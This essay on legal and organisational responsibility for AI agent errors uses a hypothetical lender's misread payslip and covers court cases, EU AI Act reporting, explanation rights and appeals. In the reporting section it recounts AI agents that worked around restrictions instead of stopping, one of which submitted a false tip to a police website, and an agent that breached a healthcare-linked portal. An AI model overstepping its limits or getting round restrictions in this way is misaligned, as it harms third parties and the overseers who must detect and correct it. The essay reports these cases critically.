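In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. According to the tribunal, Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the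 site was more accurate than another.

The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to a letter in which the lender's agent promises a deferral that the ledger does not show. It applies less well to the misread payslip, because that borrower did not rely on a false promise. The borrower would instead need a claim under the loan contract, consumer-protection law or discrimination law.

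Moffatt sued the company that had deployed the chatbot. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in a federal court in California in 2023, a job applicant is suing the software's supplier. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none of them.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed some of Mobley's discrimination claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, a person or company that acts on another's behalf. Mobley's complaint alleged that employers had handed Workday's software the task of rejecting candidates, traditionally part of their own job. Lin contrasted the software with a spreadsheet or an email program, which plays no part in deciding whom to hire. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment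 agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday denies that its software discriminates. Neither ruling decided whether it does, so the case has so far established only that a supplier in this position can face trial.

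If other courts adopt the agency theory, a system's design will affect who is liable for its decisions. A provider whose agent assesses hardship and uses its own judgement to refuse borrowers resembles Workday as Mobley describes it. A provider whose software only reads documents, while the lender's own code applies the eligibility rules, is closer to the maker of a spreadsheet. The lender can still be liable in either case, because the theory adds a defendant without releasing the employer.

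### Who should pay

An Australian parliamentary committee wants the law to guarantee the kind of result that Moffatt won. The committee's final report of 24 November 2026 makes more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Under Recommendation 22, as summarised in Neely's (2026) *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an AI agent carries out a task for which they would otherwise be responsible.

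Under that wording, responsibility falls mainly on deployers. Without an agent, the lender would decide deferrals itself, and the model's developer would have no part in them. Neely, a business adviser, concludes that a company becomes responsible for the quality of its own records, since the agent will never be the defendant. The recommendation is not yet law, and this summary does not settle how several companies should share the cost.

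In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that large developers can too easily pass liability on to deployers. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are less able to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent the harm. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees the main gaps in liability as being with model developers.

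The committee's principle divides responsibility quite well in the payslip case. The developer is best placed to stop its model confusing pay periods, but only the lender can decide how long a reviewer spends on a file. It is simpler for the borrower to claim from the lender, which can then recover whatever its contracts with suppliers allow. If a fault costs the lender $1 million and the contract caps the provider's liability at $200,000, the lender bears the other $800,000, whoever made the mistake.

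European law will not close this gap for the borrower. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, as Medsker and Virmani point out. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a borrower whose only loss was late fees could not use it against the provider.

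### If nobody could have foreseen it

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for what a learning system does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what they can foresee and control. The maker of a machine that learns cannot predict everything it will do, and the operator does not have enough control over it to be held responsible. Matthias argues that blaming either would be unjust and that the machine itself cannot take the blame, which leaves no one to hold responsible.

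The argument that nobody could have foreseen the error is strongest for a single event, because nobody at the lender or its suppliers could have known that this payslip would mislead the agent on this day. It is weaker for errors overall, because a lender that releases an agent with a known error rate expects some wrong outcomes every day, even if it doesn't know which borrowers they will affect. The lender could also have chosen a slower or narrower system.

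Medsker and Virmani blame part of the confusion about responsibility on the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral law and therefore bear responsibility. A company that attributes a failure to "autonomous behaviour" uses the word in the engineering sense but implies that the system can bear responsibility, which diverts attention from the people behind it.

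Another reply is that people can accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a sufficiently high-ranking person could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They compare this to signing a blank cheque. The lender does something similar when Denning signs the release.

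Accepting responsibility in advance works well for compensation, which the law already separates from fault when it makes employers pay for harm their staff cause, but it is less convincing for blame. If Denning properly tested, limited and monitored the agent, having signed for it doesn't make him a bad risk manager when a rare error occurs. Advance acceptance also fails if the company that made the promise cannot pay. Insurance could cover that, but Bengio and colleagues say methods for pricing agents' failures are also at an early stage.

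### Blaming the nearest person

If a company does not assign responsibility in advance, the blame for a wrong decision may fall on whoever was closest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

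One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light showed operators that a valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The valve was stuck open, and early accounts stressed the operators' errors. An unverified green tick on the lender's review screen would mislead in much the same way.

A more recent case shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The investigators also found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had spent much of the journey looking at her phone. They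 named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers as a contributing factor. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's idea is a reason to ask why only Vasquez was convicted, though it does not excuse an operator like her.

The reviewer who approved the payslip refusal is in a weaker position than the agent's designers. The reviewer probably did nothing unusual, because in most experiments people checking automated work miss more than half of the errors. The lender can check this by putting the same file, without comment, in the queues of ten other reviewers. If seven of them also approve the refusal, dismissing the first reviewer would leave the fault in place. If all ten catch the error, and the log shows that the first reviewer never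 opened the payslip, it is fair to hold that reviewer responsible.

### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

Whoever discovers the misread payslip should first stop more borrowers from receiving the same refusal. Stopping the agent completely would force staff to take over every request, so the duty supervisor could instead have the enforcement point hold every case that includes a payslip. The hold should cover approvals as well as refusals, since an agent that confuses pay periods can also overstate income. The lender should also suspend late fees and collection calls on the loans already affected, which would otherwise keep harming borrowers after the agent had stopped.

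A hurried repair can destroy the evidence of what caused the fault. Before anyone changes the instructions, the lender should save the exact version of the system, the logs and the affected files, and place a hold on their deletion. Article 73 of the EU AI Act has a similar rule for serious incidents. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers can still stop the agent and work on a repair in a separate copy.

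### Reporting, and the price of finding out late

Article 73 also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. They must report as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident or probably did, and in any case within these limits:

| Incident | Latest report after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
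| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider. For stand-alone systems, the underlying high-risk rules start in December 2027.

Most of the lender's errors would never reach a regulator this way. The Act treats an incident as serious if it causes death, an infrastructure failure, or grave harm to health, property or the environment, or if it breaches EU duties that protect fundamental rights. A single misread payslip probably meets none of these criteria. But if the agent misread payslips mainly from employers of migrant workers, the pattern could amount to discrimination, and the lender would have to treat it differently. The lender would discover such a pattern only by looking at the cases together.

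The deadlines start on the day the company becomes aware, so a company that notices nothing for two months has not missed a deadline. A case outside the Act shows why this is a serious weakness. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July.

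The police site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Their objection is reasonable, because Anthropic's monitoring did nothing to keep the impact small. If a detective had believed the tip, it could have influenced a murder investigation for two months before anyone withdrew it. Anthropic both developed and used the model, so divided responsibility between companies does not explain the delay. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

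At the lender, two months is about 42 working days. A fault that wrongly refuses ten borrowers a day would affect 420 people in that time, many of them with two missed payments by the end. Correcting their cases at 20 minutes each would take 140 hours. If the lender found the fault on the first day, correcting the ten cases would take a little over three hours.

The people affected can shorten the delay if they know whom to tell. Bengio and colleagues describe how OpenAI's ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs its requests to websites so that a site can verify where they came from. If the Philadelphia tip had carried such a signature and the site had checked it, the police could have contacted Anthropic that day. The lender's equivalent is a line in each letter stating that an AI system made the decision, with a case number and the phone number of Amadi's team.

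Disclosure was also slow in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to the healthcare system in June 2026. The public did not learn of it until September, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In October, a parliamentary committee recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company would support mandatory reporting.

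Australia has not yet imposed time limits for reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the government accepted a review's proposals, which ask officials to consider such limits but set no rule or start date. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop systems, and liability and redress among ten gaps in the country's AI regulation.

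### Explaining the decision to the borrower

The borrower may be owed an explanation, separate from any report to a regulator. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when it bases a decision on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Whether a refused deferral qualifies depends on whether the agent counts as evaluating creditworthiness.

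The GDPR may give people a right to an explanation where Article 86 does not. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led to a customer being refused a mobile phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an intelligible account of how the company used their data, and that a formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the result.

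For the misread payslip, that is easy to do. The lender could write:

> We refused your request because we recorded your income as $1,500 a month. Your payslip covers two weeks, so your monthly income is about $3,250, and you qualify for a deferral. An AI system made this mistake and our reviewer did not notice it.

This admits fault, and the lender's lawyers may object to it. But a borrower who is told only that an automated assessment found them ineligible has nothing to check, and could reasonably assume that the figure was right. The explanation should come from the stored record, not from the agent's own account of its reasons.

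### Correction and appeal

To correct the error, the lender has to grant the deferral from the date of the original request, refund the late fees and ask the credit agency to remove the missed payments. It then has to find every other borrower with a fortnightly payslip who was assessed by the same version of the agent, including those who never complained. Corrections can fail, as Wells Fargo's did, so Marsh should have a sample of the corrected accounts checked a month later.

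Some borrowers will dispute a refusal that the lender still believes is right. An appeal does little good if the same agent rereads the same file or the original reviewer defends their answer. US mortgage-servicing rules that took effect in 2014 let borrowers appeal many refusals of a loan modification within 14 days, and required the servicer to have different staff review the appeal and answer within 30 days.

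The lender could apply the same rule to deferrals, and suspend late fees until it has answered. If borrowers appealed one in twenty of its 200 daily refusals, the ten appeals, at 20 minutes each, would take a little over three hours of staff time a day. The person who hears the appeal should see the borrower's documents before the agent's conclusion and have the authority to grant the deferral without asking Marsh. When a borrower wins, the lender should add the case to its stored tests, so that the next version of the agent has to read that payslip correctly before release.
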